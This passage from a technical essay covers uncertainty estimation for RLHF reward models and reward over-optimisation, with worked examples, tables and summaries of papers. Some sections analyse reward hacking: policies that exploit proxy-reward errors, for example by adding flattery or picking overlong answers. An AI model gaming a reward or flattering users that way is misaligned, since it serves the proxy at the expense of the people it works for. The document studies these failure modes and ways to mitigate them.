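For a large network, H is too big to store, so developers apply the approximation to a small subset of the weights. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) uses only the head, which has about 512 parameters. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) covers more of the network with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weight matrices fixed and trains a small correction to each. The corrections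 had about 6 million parameters in total, so H would still have 36 trillion entries and has to be simplified further. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) applies this version to a reward model with 70 million parameters. Both methods run after training and leave the fitted rewards unchanged.

One can also estimate the variance of a single reward difference without computing H. Kallus and McInerney (2022), in *The Implicit Delta Method*, add a small multiple ε of the quantity of interest to the log-likelihood, refit once, and divide the resulting change in that quantity by ε. For small ε this ratio approximates cᵀH⁻¹c. The quantity changes less when the data determine it more precisely. When A beats B in 8 of 10 comparisons, setting ε = 0.1 changes the estimated reward difference from 1.386 to 1.450, which gives a variance of 0.64, compared with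 0.625 from the Fisher information. The proof requires positive information in every direction, which a flexible network lacks. The method also needs a separate training run for each reward difference.

### Ensembles

An ensemble is a set of reward models trained on the same task with different random seeds, and sometimes on different samples of the data. The spread of their predictions is used to estimate uncertainty. To save compute, the models often share a frozen network and differ only in their heads, or share a network but have separate LoRA adapters.

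Training moves each ensemble member toward the maximum of the likelihood, so an ensemble usually samples points near the peak and leaves the edge of the likelihood region unexplored. In the extreme case of a linear head with a finite and unique maximum-likelihood estimate, every head trained to convergence on the same data reaches the same weights, so the disagreement is zero however few comparisons there are. Along a null direction, such as the untested weight on French, each head keeps its random starting weight, so the disagreement reflects the spread of the starting weights.

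Disagreement between ensemble members has a statistical meaning when each member is trained on resampled data. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) randomly gave each comparison a weight of 0 or 2 for each member. For a linear head with plenty of data, the variance between members then approximates the sandwich variance, but the method worked poorly for their 417-million-parameter language model. They generated labels with another reward model so that they knew the true choice probabilities, and found a rank correlation of at most 0.36 between the ensemble's disagreement and its actual error. They suspected that the members were too similar because all of them started from the same pretrained model.

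Later results support that explanation. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed and fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 models with 3 billion parameters had nearly equal accuracy on held-out comparisons of summaries (mean 71.4%, standard deviation 0.8 points). But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time. Reward models that shared a pretraining run agreed more, including when they were wrong.

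Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, found that the longer ensemble members train together on next-word prediction before separating, the less they disagree, and that the decline follows a power law. They conclude that LoRA ensembles, and methods such as Laplace that explore the area around one trained network, miss some of the uncertainty. When the model is too small to represent the right answer, even fully separate members can all make the same error, which their disagreement can't reveal.

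Developers can train an ensemble so that its members differ more. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) pairs each of 20 heads with a separate random network and adds the two outputs, which discourages the heads from converging on one function. The developer chooses the scale of the random networks, and that scale helps determine how much the heads disagree where the data don't constrain the reward, much as the penalty helped determine the profile there.

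Löhr, Mohr and colleagues (2025), in *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood*, instead try to approximate the likelihood region itself. They first train one model as well as they can, then train an ensemble, stopping each member when its likelihood reaches a chosen fraction of the best model's. The fractions are spread between a cut-off and 1, and the profile threshold of 3.84 corresponds to a cut-off of 0.15. To make the members differ, they start each one with a large bias towards a different class. That wouldn't work for a reward model, because a constant added to every reward cancels out of each comparison, so the members would need to start with different feature weights. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) avoids training an ensemble by shifting the fitted model's outputs directly, which takes less compute but explores only the shifts one chooses to try.

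### Dropout

Dropout randomly sets some of a network's internal values to zero during training, to reduce overfitting. Monte Carlo dropout continues to do this after training, scores the same response many times, and uses the variation in the scores as an estimate of uncertainty.

For a linear head, suppose we drop each feature with probability q, scale the rest up by 1/(1 − q) so that the average score doesn't change, and apply the same pattern to both responses. The variance of the reward difference is then

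q/(1 − q) × Σ (wₖcₖ)².

The number of comparisons doesn't appear in this formula. In the running example, q = 0.1 gives a standard deviation of 1.05 for the two drafts, which happens to be close to the correct standard error of 1.07. With 100 times as many comparisons and the same win rates, the correct standard error would fall to 0.11, but the dropout standard deviation would stay at 1.05 unless the developer changed q. A feature with a weight of zero adds nothing to the variance, even if its weight is zero only because no comparison tested it.

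Dropout samples weights around the fitted ones, from a distribution whose shape depends on the dropout rate and the fitted weights. The samples may extend well outside the likelihood region in some directions and fall far short of its edge in others.

### Uncertainty in a score and in a difference

Laplace, ensemble and dropout methods often report an interval for each response's score. This can mislead, because each prompt has a free constant that comparisons can't determine, and each ensemble member may settle on a different one. Suppose two members score two responses like this:

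| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Member 2 | −3 | −1 |
| Member 2 plus 10 | 7 | 9 |

The last two rows predict the same choices. But if we give each response the lower of the two members' scores, a common cautious choice, B wins with member 2's original scores and A wins after we add 10 to both. The average of the members ranks B first either way. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that such constants make the minimum and median meaningless, and they fix this by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each training pair. This centres the scores near zero on the training data, although the members' scores can still diverge on new prompts. Subtracting each member's score for a fixed reference response to the same prompt removes the constant exactly.

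Fixing the constant still leaves the problem noted earlier, that errors in two scores based on the same weights are correlated. The uncertainty in the difference therefore depends on their covariance:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

Suppose two answers, A and B, are each 500 words long, and all of A's claims are correct but only 90% of B's are. With the weights and standard errors from the running example, their scores have standard errors of 1.08 and 1.07, almost entirely because the effect of length is uncertain. Since the answers are equally long, this uncertainty cancels when B's score is subtracted from A's, leaving a difference of 0.1α.

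| Method | 95% interval for A − B |
|---|---|
| Interval for the difference itself | 0.14 to 0.26 |
| Adding the two variances | −2.8 to 3.2 |
| Subtracting opposite endpoints | −4.0 to 4.4 |

Only the correct interval shows that A is better. Adding the variances can also make an interval too narrow. Suppose accuracy and length had a correlation of 0.95 in the training comparisons, so that overestimating one weight goes with underestimating the other. For the difference in reward between an accurate answer of negligible length and a wrong answer of 500 words, adding the variances gives a standard error of 3.4 instead of the correct 4.2. Subtracting opposite endpoints never makes the interval too narrow if the standard errors are right, but it can make the interval too wide to be useful.

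*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) trains a network to output a mean and a variance for each response, and adds the variances to compare two responses, A and B. This is correct if the variances describe independent noise in each score, but not if they describe uncertainty about weights that the scores share. Computing the uncertainty of the score difference directly avoids this mistake with almost no extra work. With a Laplace approximation, one uses the gradient of the difference. With an ensemble, one subtracts B's score from A's within each member before measuring the spread, and with dropout one does the same for each dropout pattern.

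### Comparing the methods

*RewardUQ* (2026), from researchers at ETH Zurich, compares four ways of attaching uncertainty to a reward model:

- 20 small neural-network heads on a frozen language model
- 8 LoRA corrections, each with its own head
- 20 dropout patterns in a language model trained directly on the comparisons, with rewards computed from how much training changed each response's probability
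- a single linear head with a Laplace approximation

The team started from Qwen3 general language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork-Reward-V2 models with 0.6 to 8 billion. The Skywork models are Qwen3 models already trained as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs. The team trained on three datasets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons and tested on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models. They ran the LoRA and dropout methods only on models of up to 4 billion parameters because these methods require a lot of compute. The main metric rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones. A prediction is confident if the intervals for the two responses' scores don't overlap.

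No method was best in every setting. The Laplace head scored highest in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of heads when trained on the smallest dataset, UltraFeedback. The choice of starting model and its size mattered most. Both frozen-network methods did much better with Skywork models, and with general Qwen3 models they did worse than LoRA and dropout, which can adapt the features. This is consistent with the limits of profiling only the head, which gives an interval that excludes uncertainty in the features. With a Skywork model, the excluded uncertainty includes that from the 26 million other comparisons that helped shape the features.

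For Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters trained on UltraFeedback, predicted choice probabilities differed from observed frequencies by less than 0.1 on average for every method, and the error for the bounds was below 0.01. Across all settings, the error for the probabilities was typically below 0.10 and the error for the bounds below 0.04, although the bounds from the ensemble of heads were much worse for the 32-billion-parameter model.

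These figures don't show that the intervals have 95% coverage. The bound error counts only cases where the average bound in a group of predictions falls on the wrong side of the observed frequency, so an interval from 0 to 1 for every pair would get a perfect score. *RewardUQ* builds the bounds for each pair by subtracting opposite endpoints, which tends to make them wide. Its confidence test would find no confident preference between the two 500-word answers above.

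The methods don't use the same confidence level either. The team set the intervals at 2 standard deviations for the ensembles and dropout, but at 0.5 for the Laplace head. To save computation, it also left the factor p(1 − p) out of the Laplace head's curvature matrix. That factor is at most 0.25, so where the comparisons outweigh the penalty, omitting it at least halves the standard error. The interval for a single score is then at most 13% as wide as the usual 95% Wald interval.

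*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) also finds that no existing method is reliably best. It tests whether the predictions a method labels as certain are more accurate than randomly chosen ones. Dropout, ensembles and methods that calibrate their intervals on held-out data generally pass, but their performance varies across three preference datasets. A method can pass even if its intervals are far too wide or too narrow, because the test only checks how it ranks predictions by uncertainty. Checking the width would require response pairs that many people have judged, so that each interval could be compared with a measured win rate.

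## How uncertainty in the reward becomes over-optimisation

Best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning both search for responses with a high proxy reward, which is the score the fitted reward model gives. Some responses score highly because people would like them, and others because the reward model overrates them. The search finds both kinds, so the proxy reward rises faster than the true reward. In over-optimisation, the proxy reward keeps rising after the true reward has stopped rising or begun to fall. Random error in the reward model's weights is enough to produce the gap between the two rewards, but usually not to make the true reward fall.

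### Searching with noisy weights

Suppose the reward is linear and the features φ of the reference policy's responses are independent standard normal variables. The true weights are w and the fitted weights are ŵ = w + e. We assume that the error e is orthogonal to w, which is nearly true of an error in a random direction when there are many features.

The proxy reward of a random response is ŵ·φ, which is normal with mean zero and standard deviation |ŵ|, the length of the fitted weight vector. Best-of-N therefore raises the proxy reward by |ŵ| × m_N on average, where m_N is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws.

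To find the true reward, split φ into a part along ŵ and a part at right angles to it. Selection depends only on the part along ŵ, so the other part still averages zero. The chosen response therefore has average features m_N × ŵ/|ŵ|, and its average true reward is

(w·ŵ/|ŵ|) × m_N = |w|²/√(|w|² + |e|²) × m_N.

With w and e both of length 1, the gains are:

| N | KL divergence | Proxy gain | True gain | Gain if w were known |
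|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

The proxy reward promises twice what the policy delivers, but the true reward still rises with every increase in N.

KL-penalised training behaves the same way. The optimal policy multiplies each response's probability by exp(ŵ·φ/β), which moves the average features from zero to ŵ/β. The KL divergence is |ŵ|²/(2β²), so the proxy gain is |ŵ|√(2KL) and the true gain is (w·ŵ/|ŵ|)√(2KL). Both are proportional to the square root of the divergence, so their ratio stays constant. The true reward rises throughout if w·ŵ is positive and falls throughout if it is negative, so a linear reward with normal features can't produce a rise followed by a fall.

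More data shrinks the gap between the true gain and the proxy gain. Suppose a developer fits 4,096 such features to 62,000 comparisons between responses from the reference policy, and w has length 1. Ordinary large-sample theory, which ignores the inflation of weights described earlier, gives an error of length 0.43 in the estimate of w. The true gain is then about 85% of the proxy gain, rising to about 96% with four times as many comparisons.

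### Why an unbiased estimate still disappoints

The fitted weights in this example are unbiased, since the errors average zero over repeated datasets. The disappointment comes from choosing the response with the highest estimate. Suppose three responses all have a true reward of zero, and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse in the context of business decisions.

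*Valuing Winners* (2026) gives three definitions of this shortfall for randomised experiments, two of which are useful here. The first compares the winner's estimate with the winner's own true value, and the second with the best true value available. For N = 1,000 in the table, the first shortfall is 4.6 − 2.3 = 2.3 and the second is 4.6 − 3.2 = 1.4.

Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian estimates, which avoid the first shortfall. Let T be the comparison data, and let the proxy reward of each response be its posterior mean, E[true reward | T]. Any rule for choosing a response can use only T and the set of candidates. If the candidates provide no information about the true rewards beyond T, the chosen response's expected true reward given T equals its proxy reward. The expected gap between the two is therefore zero, however hard the policy optimises.

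A maximum-likelihood estimate lacks this property, even if it is unbiased. An estimate is unbiased if, for a fixed true reward, its average over possible datasets equals that reward. But a developer has only one dataset and does not know the true reward.

In the linear example, suppose the true weights and the errors come from normal distributions with equal variances. The posterior mean is then ŵ/2. For best-of-1,000, using it lowers the predicted gain from 4.6 to 2.3, which matches the true gain. The true gain stays at 2.3 because halving every score doesn't change which response scores highest.

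In KL-penalised training it also changes the policy. With β at 0.5, the results are:

| Weights used in training | Promised gain | True gain | KL divergence | True gain − β × KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Maximum likelihood | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Posterior mean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The last column is the objective the developer wanted to maximise. Training on the maximum-likelihood weights moves the policy so far that the KL penalty cancels the entire gain in true reward.

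The posterior mean can also change which response best-of-N selects if the data are uneven. It shrinks weights more when fewer comparisons have tested them, so responses that rely on poorly tested features rank lower.

If the proxy reward is a correct posterior mean, the winner's average true reward can't fall as N grows, because it equals the winner's average proxy reward, which never falls. The posterior mean is correct only if the choice model is right and the prior matches the rewards that people really have. If the developer's prior variance in the linear example were four times too large, the predicted gain for best-of-1,000 would be 3.7 instead of 2.3.

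### What makes the true reward fall

A fall can come from a fitted reward with the wrong shape. Suppose people like longer answers up to 500 words, with each extra 100 words worth 0.49, and lose 0.49 for each 100 words beyond that. If all the compared answers had fewer than 500 words, a linear fit is exactly right for them. Now let the reference policy write equally accurate answers that average 300 words, with a standard deviation of 100. Best-of-N picks the longest. Measured from a 300-word answer, the rewards are:

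| N | Average length chosen | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 454 words | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 551 | 1.23 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 624 | 1.59 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 685 | 1.89 | 0.07 |

Only 2% of the reference policy's answers exceed 500 words, so a test on ordinary answers would barely reveal the error. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe this as the general pattern, in which strong optimisation pushes a policy towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score.

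In *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, Halder and Pehlevan (2025) solve a related model exactly. A system draws k numerical predictions, and a judge favours those closest to its own target. When the target is close enough to the truth, the error falls steadily as k grows. When it is far off, the error is lowest at a finite k, and further draws bring the chosen prediction closer to the wrong target. They also found a finite best k in experiments where language models answered school mathematics problems and other models scored the answers.

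Heavy-tailed errors can also make the true reward fall. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the true reward is standard normal, the error is independent of it, and the proxy reward is their sum. If the error is normal with variance 3, the average true reward is 2.5 for responses with a proxy reward of 10 and 5 for those with a proxy reward of 20. If the error instead has a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has the same variance but a heavy tail, those averages are about 0.4 and 0.2. With the heavy tail, an extreme proxy reward nearly always comes from an extreme error, so the average true reward falls back towards the reference policy's average.

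*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty doesn't rule out over-optimisation. Suppose the probability of an error above t is 1/t³ under the reference policy. A new policy could produce an error above one million in one response out of 100,000 and otherwise copy the reference policy. This would raise the average proxy reward by at least 10, at a KL divergence of only 0.0003, and leave the true reward unchanged. The paper also proves that if the error is light-tailed and independent of an unbounded, light-tailed true reward, weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit.

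Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found none. For Starling 7B-alpha, the rewards of 16,000 responses written by a Llama model were roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences with high rewards, but the sequences they found were so improbable that using the best one 1% of the time would produce a divergence of 13 and raise the average reward by about 0.02. Both tests measured the whole reward rather than the error alone, though a heavy-tailed error would normally show up in either test. Kwa and colleagues also doubt that real errors are independent of the true reward.

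When errors do depend on the true reward, even normal distributions can produce a fall. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, consider questions with right and wrong answers. Suppose the scores of right answers are normal with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers are normal with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers have more variable scores, best-of-N first improves and then deteriorates. The highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring right one at roughly

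N = exp((μ_c − μ_w)²/(2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

With means one unit apart and standard deviations of 1 and 1.3, this is about 260. It falls to about 7 if the second standard deviation is 1.5. The formula gives the scale of the turning point, not the exact best N.

Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a language model with a mathematics or coding problem. Right answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, and in some settings accuracy fell as N grew. A reward model that is more uncertain about wrong answers than right ones would produce this pattern.

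Finally, a policy can run up a cost along a direction that no comparison tested. Suppose half of the reference policy's answers are accurate and accuracy is worth 2. Suppose also that the compared answers never differed in how much they flattered the user. Flattery, measured in standard deviations, has a true weight of −0.3, but the fitted weight happens to be 0.3 because training left it at its starting value. KL-penalised training gives:

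| β | Proxy gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.14 | 0.78 |
| 0.25 | 1.36 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 1.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 2.80 | −0.80 |

Early in optimisation, most of the gain comes from accuracy. At β = 0.5, 98% of answers are already accurate, so further optimisation mostly adds flattery. More comparisons of the same kind would not help, because they set neither an upper nor a lower bound on the reward for flattery.

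### The first measured curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of over-optimisation in language models. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at every stage of optimisation, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. For each of 100,000 pairs of responses, the label always marked the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller proxy models on 90,000 of those labels, optimised against the proxies, and tracked the gold score.

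Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The gold reward followed

- d(a − bd) for best-of-N
- d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning

where a and b are fitted constants that differ between the two methods. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b), and the reinforcement-learning curve at d = exp(a/b − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

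Larger proxy models had smaller values of b, so their gold reward fell less. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, the proxies were barely better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times didn't help, but collecting four times as many did. In reinforcement learning, the KL penalty acted like early stopping. It ended the run at a smaller divergence but didn't improve the gold reward at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

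They point out that independent normal errors could not have caused the fall, for the reason given above. They attribute the linear term a partly to such errors and the fall mainly to proxies that fail outside their training distribution. The quadratic shape fits that account. The proxy reward rose roughly in proportion to d, so the curve would have the form d(a − bd) if the true reward were a quadratic function of the proxy reward, as it might be if people preferred longer answers only up to a point.

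One example from Gao and colleagues is the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The top answer of 100 was a muddled sentence about a tornado, with a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The top answer of 30,000 was about potholes, and its gold score of 0.55 was higher than that of "A sponge". The method measures the gap between the proxy and the gold model but not the gap between the gold model and what people want, a limit that Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

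Similar curves appear in methods that train a policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning formula to such policies, using GPT-4's judgements as the true reward. It also finds that smaller models extrapolate more strongly from simple features such as length.

### How much a given number of comparisons can support

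Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives one from a deliberately simple model. The model has a large pool of possible responses, whose true rewards are independent normal draws with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response is suitable for a given prompt with probability p. The developer has M comparisons, chosen without knowledge of the rewards. The reference policy picks suitable responses without regard to reward, so its average reward is μ.

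For any policy that uses the comparisons and stays within a KL divergence of K from the reference policy, the average true gain is at most

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

One of the proof's two bounds on the gain uses the divergence K. Let R be the reward of a response. By a standard inequality, for any t > 0, the policy's average of t(R − μ) is at most K plus the logarithm of the reference policy's average of exp(t(R − μ)). For normal rewards, that logarithm is at most t²σ²/2, so dividing by t bounds the gain by K/t + tσ²/2. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

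The data limit the policy's reward because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The data contain no information about any other response, so every other response has an expected reward of μ. The policy therefore can't do better than the best suitable response among those compared. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses are suitable, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws exceeds μ by at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

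With p at 0.01, the data set a ceiling of 2.3σ for 600 comparisons and 4.2σ for 300,000. Doubling the larger dataset would raise its ceiling by only 4%. With 300,000 comparisons, the data become the tighter limit once K passes 8.7, roughly the divergence of best-of-16,000. Although p is unknown in practice, the rule still shows that ten times as many comparisons justify about ten times as many drafts.

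Aouad and colleagues also show that, for large K and M, a policy can achieve a gain within a factor of √2 of the upper bound, even if the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model instead of always favouring the better response. Their method compares every pair among about √(2M) responses once and ranks the responses by their share of wins. The proxy reward is the posterior mean, so there is no expected gap. The theory therefore explains why the true gain levels off when K outgrows the data, but not why it falls.

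To test the rule, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A language model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 300 separate pairs per prompt. The training sets ranged from 600 comparisons on two prompts to 300,000 on all 1,000. For each proxy, they ran best-of-N on 128 new prompts with N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward at any N. They then fitted four curves to ten such peaks, each with a free intercept and slope. The table shows the share of variance (R²) that each curve explained for the smallest proxy:

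| Labels | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always favour the better response | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| Bradley–Terry noise | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |

Peak reward clearly grows far more slowly than √M. The evidence for √(log M) over log M is much weaker, because the two have almost the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. A straight line in log M that matches √(log M) at both ends of that range is never off by more than about 4% of the total rise. With noiseless labels, the predicted curve fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies, but the difference was not significant for the smallest. With noisy labels, where 34% of the choices differed from the noiseless ones, the predicted curve explained 95% to 96% of the variance. Replacing best-of-N with an approximation to KL-penalised training gave nearly the same results.

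None of the four curves levels off, although the linear model predicts that the gain should. With a fixed number of features, enough comparisons determine every weight, and the gain at a given K approaches its maximum of |w|√(2K). The logarithmic ceiling comes from assuming that one response's reward gives no information about another's, apart from the rough allowance made by p. Aouad and colleagues also note that real gold scores weren't exactly normally distributed, but skewed towards low scores in all four prompts they examined. They haven't yet tested the rule with human preferences or with policies whose weights change during training.

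### When the starting point is better than average

In that model, useless data at worst leaves the policy at the reference policy's average. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion about AI systems that can bring about a vast range of outcomes. They ask how many bits of information about the true reward a proxy must contain before a highly capable system can safely maximise it.

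In their simplest case, each conceivable outcome has an independent 1% chance of being safe. Ordinary behaviour leads to a safe outcome 90% of the time, because it mostly leaves the world as it is. Only one outcome in a million is attainable, and the designer doesn't know which ones when specifying the reward. The system can identify them, and it picks the one with the highest proxy reward. If the proxy contains no information about safety, the result is safe only 1% of the time.

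To raise the chance of a safe outcome from 1% to 50%, the proxy has to rank a safe outcome first in about half of a million possible situations. This requires at least 2.3 bits per situation, the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads 50% of the time and one that lands heads 1% of the time, or 2.3 million bits in total. A comparison label supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 million comparisons. If one outcome in a billion were attainable, the minimum would be 2.3 billion.

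This can happen even when the proxy is a posterior mean given the designer's information. If such a proxy put the chance of safety at 1%, the actual chance would be 1%. It goes wrong because it leaves out the evidence that ordinary behaviour tends to have good outcomes. The earlier argument for posterior means assumed that the set of candidates carries no such evidence. A language model has a similar starting advantage because its reference policy mostly writes sensible text, but comparisons between two sensible answers don't show what makes them sensible.

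The bound depends heavily on the assumption that outcomes have independent rewards. Marklund and colleagues extend it to groups of outcomes that share a reward, and argue that the number of groups would still be enormous. But if the two-weight reward in the running example were right, about 22 bits would be enough to specify both weights to within 0.01 over a range from −10 to 10, and so to rank every possible response. The amount of information needed for a safe proxy therefore depends on how much structure human preferences have, which is assumed in the theorem, not measured.

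Marklund and colleagues also prove that limited optimisation can help. However few bits the designer can supply, some combination of proxy and KL penalty strength will do better than ordinary behaviour, provided that some of the best default policies turn out better than others. The proof doesn't show how to find the right strength. Aouad and colleagues found the best N in their experiments using the gold reward, which a developer optimising for real people doesn't have.

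## Optimising against a lower confidence bound

Pessimism means optimising a lower confidence bound on the reward instead of the estimate. This credits a policy only with improvements that hold under every reward function that fits the comparisons reasonably well. A high estimated reward adds little to the bound if it depends on a weight that the comparisons constrain poorly.

### The worst reward that fits the data

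Let C be the likelihood region, the set of weights for which twice the loss in log-likelihood is at most some cut-off q. Define a policy's gain under weights w as its average reward minus that of the reference policy π₀. The pessimistic policy maximises

[minimum over w in C of gain(π, w)] − β × KL(π, π₀).

For a fixed policy, the gain is a prediction of the reward model. The prediction profile's interval contains a value z exactly when some weights in C produce a gain of z, so the worst gain in C is the lower end of that interval.

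If the reward is linear, let c be the average features under π minus those under π₀, so that the gain is w·c. With fitted weights ŵ and information matrix H, the quadratic approximation behind the Laplace interval then gives

worst gain = ŵ·c − √q × √(cᵀH⁻¹c).

The lower confidence bound on a policy's gain is the estimated gain minus √q standard errors, where q is the chi-squared cut-off. The usual 95% cut-off of 3.84 subtracts 1.96 standard errors, which is valid only for a policy chosen before seeing the data. An optimiser searches for the policy with the highest lower bound, and some policies' bounds will be too high by chance. The joint cut-off avoids this problem because it covers every policy at once. For a reward model with two weights, the joint cut-off is 5.99, which subtracts 2.45 standard errors.

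Take the running example, with estimates of 1.99 for accuracy and 0.49 per hundred words. Suppose the reference answer has 200 words and half its claims are correct. Four drafts compare with it as follows:

| Draft | Estimated gain | Standard error | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct, 200 words | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.62 |
| All correct, 300 words | 1.49 | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| Half correct, 700 words | 2.45 | 1.03 | −0.07 |
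| None correct, 700 words | 1.45 | 1.04 | −1.10 |

Ordinary best-of-4 returns the half-correct 700-word draft, while the pessimistic rule returns the accurate 300-word one, because the longer draft's higher estimated reward depends on extrapolating the effect of length from 100 words to 500.

### Why the gain needs a reference

Without a reference, the worst case would be meaningless because it would be minus infinity for every policy. Comparisons leave a free constant for every prompt, so for any reward function in C, there is another that fits equally well and scores every response lower by any chosen amount. Fixing the constant by convention makes the worst case finite, but the result then depends on the convention, as with Liu, Lu and Sun's best-of-N rule.

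*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) introduced pessimism for rewards fitted to comparisons. Comparisons can leave the uncertainty in an answer's own score unlimited, so the method subtracts a reference vector from the features. In the paper's example, two answers have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them tests only the second weight, and both scores also depend on the first. Subtracting the second answer's features from both leaves (0, 1) and (0, 0), which removes the first weight from both scores.

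The choice of reference can decide which answer is selected. In the earlier example, which compared an accurate draft with a wrong one 500 words longer, the interval for the reward difference was −2.60 to 1.63. The wrong draft has a lower bound of −1.63 if the accurate draft is the reference, and the accurate draft has a lower bound of −2.60 if the wrong draft is the reference, so the reference wins either way. Because a pessimistic rule keeps the reference when the data can't separate two answers, the reference should be an answer the developer would be content to keep. The reference policy's usual output is a natural choice.

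### Untested directions

If no comparison tested a feature, C places no limit on its weight. Any policy that changes the feature's average then has a worst-case gain of minus infinity. In the example where people compared only answers in the same language, the pessimistic policy must produce the same share of French answers as the reference policy.

The same rule prevents the fall in true reward in the earlier flattery example, where the untested weight on flattery was fitted as 0.3 but was really −0.3. Suppose the developer knows the weight on accuracy precisely. KL-penalised training gives these true gains:

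| β | Using the fitted weights | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | −0.80 | 1.00 |

The developer could also assume that the weight on flattery lies between −1 and 1, which makes the penalty finite. The policy still doesn't change the amount of flattery, because either raising or lowering it would be harmful under some allowed weight. A policy optimised for the true weight would do better by flattering less, with a gain of 1.14 at β = 0.5.

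This requires the model to have a separate weight for flattery. If a network feature mixes flattery with politeness, and the preference data cover politeness, the interval for that feature's weight may be narrow and the penalty small.

### When the plain estimate fails

Zhu and colleagues construct a case in which the plain estimate keeps failing however much data arrives. Four answers have these features and true rewards:

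| Answer | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | −0.9 |
| B | (1, 0) | −1 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 |
| D | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

The paper's version has a third feature, which is zero for all four answers. People compare A with B many times but B with C only once. The true weight on the first feature is −1, but B has a 27% chance of winning its single comparison with C. If it does, the fitted weight is positive, and the plain estimate ranks A or B above D, the best answer, whose true reward is at least 1 point higher. More comparisons of A with B don't help, because they reveal only the second weight.

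Suppose the reference is now C. D's gain is the second weight, which the many comparisons of A with B determine precisely. The gains of A and B also include the first weight, whose interval after one win for B extends down to −1.76, so the pessimistic rule rejects both. It may at first return C, a loss of 0.1, but with enough comparisons it returns D.

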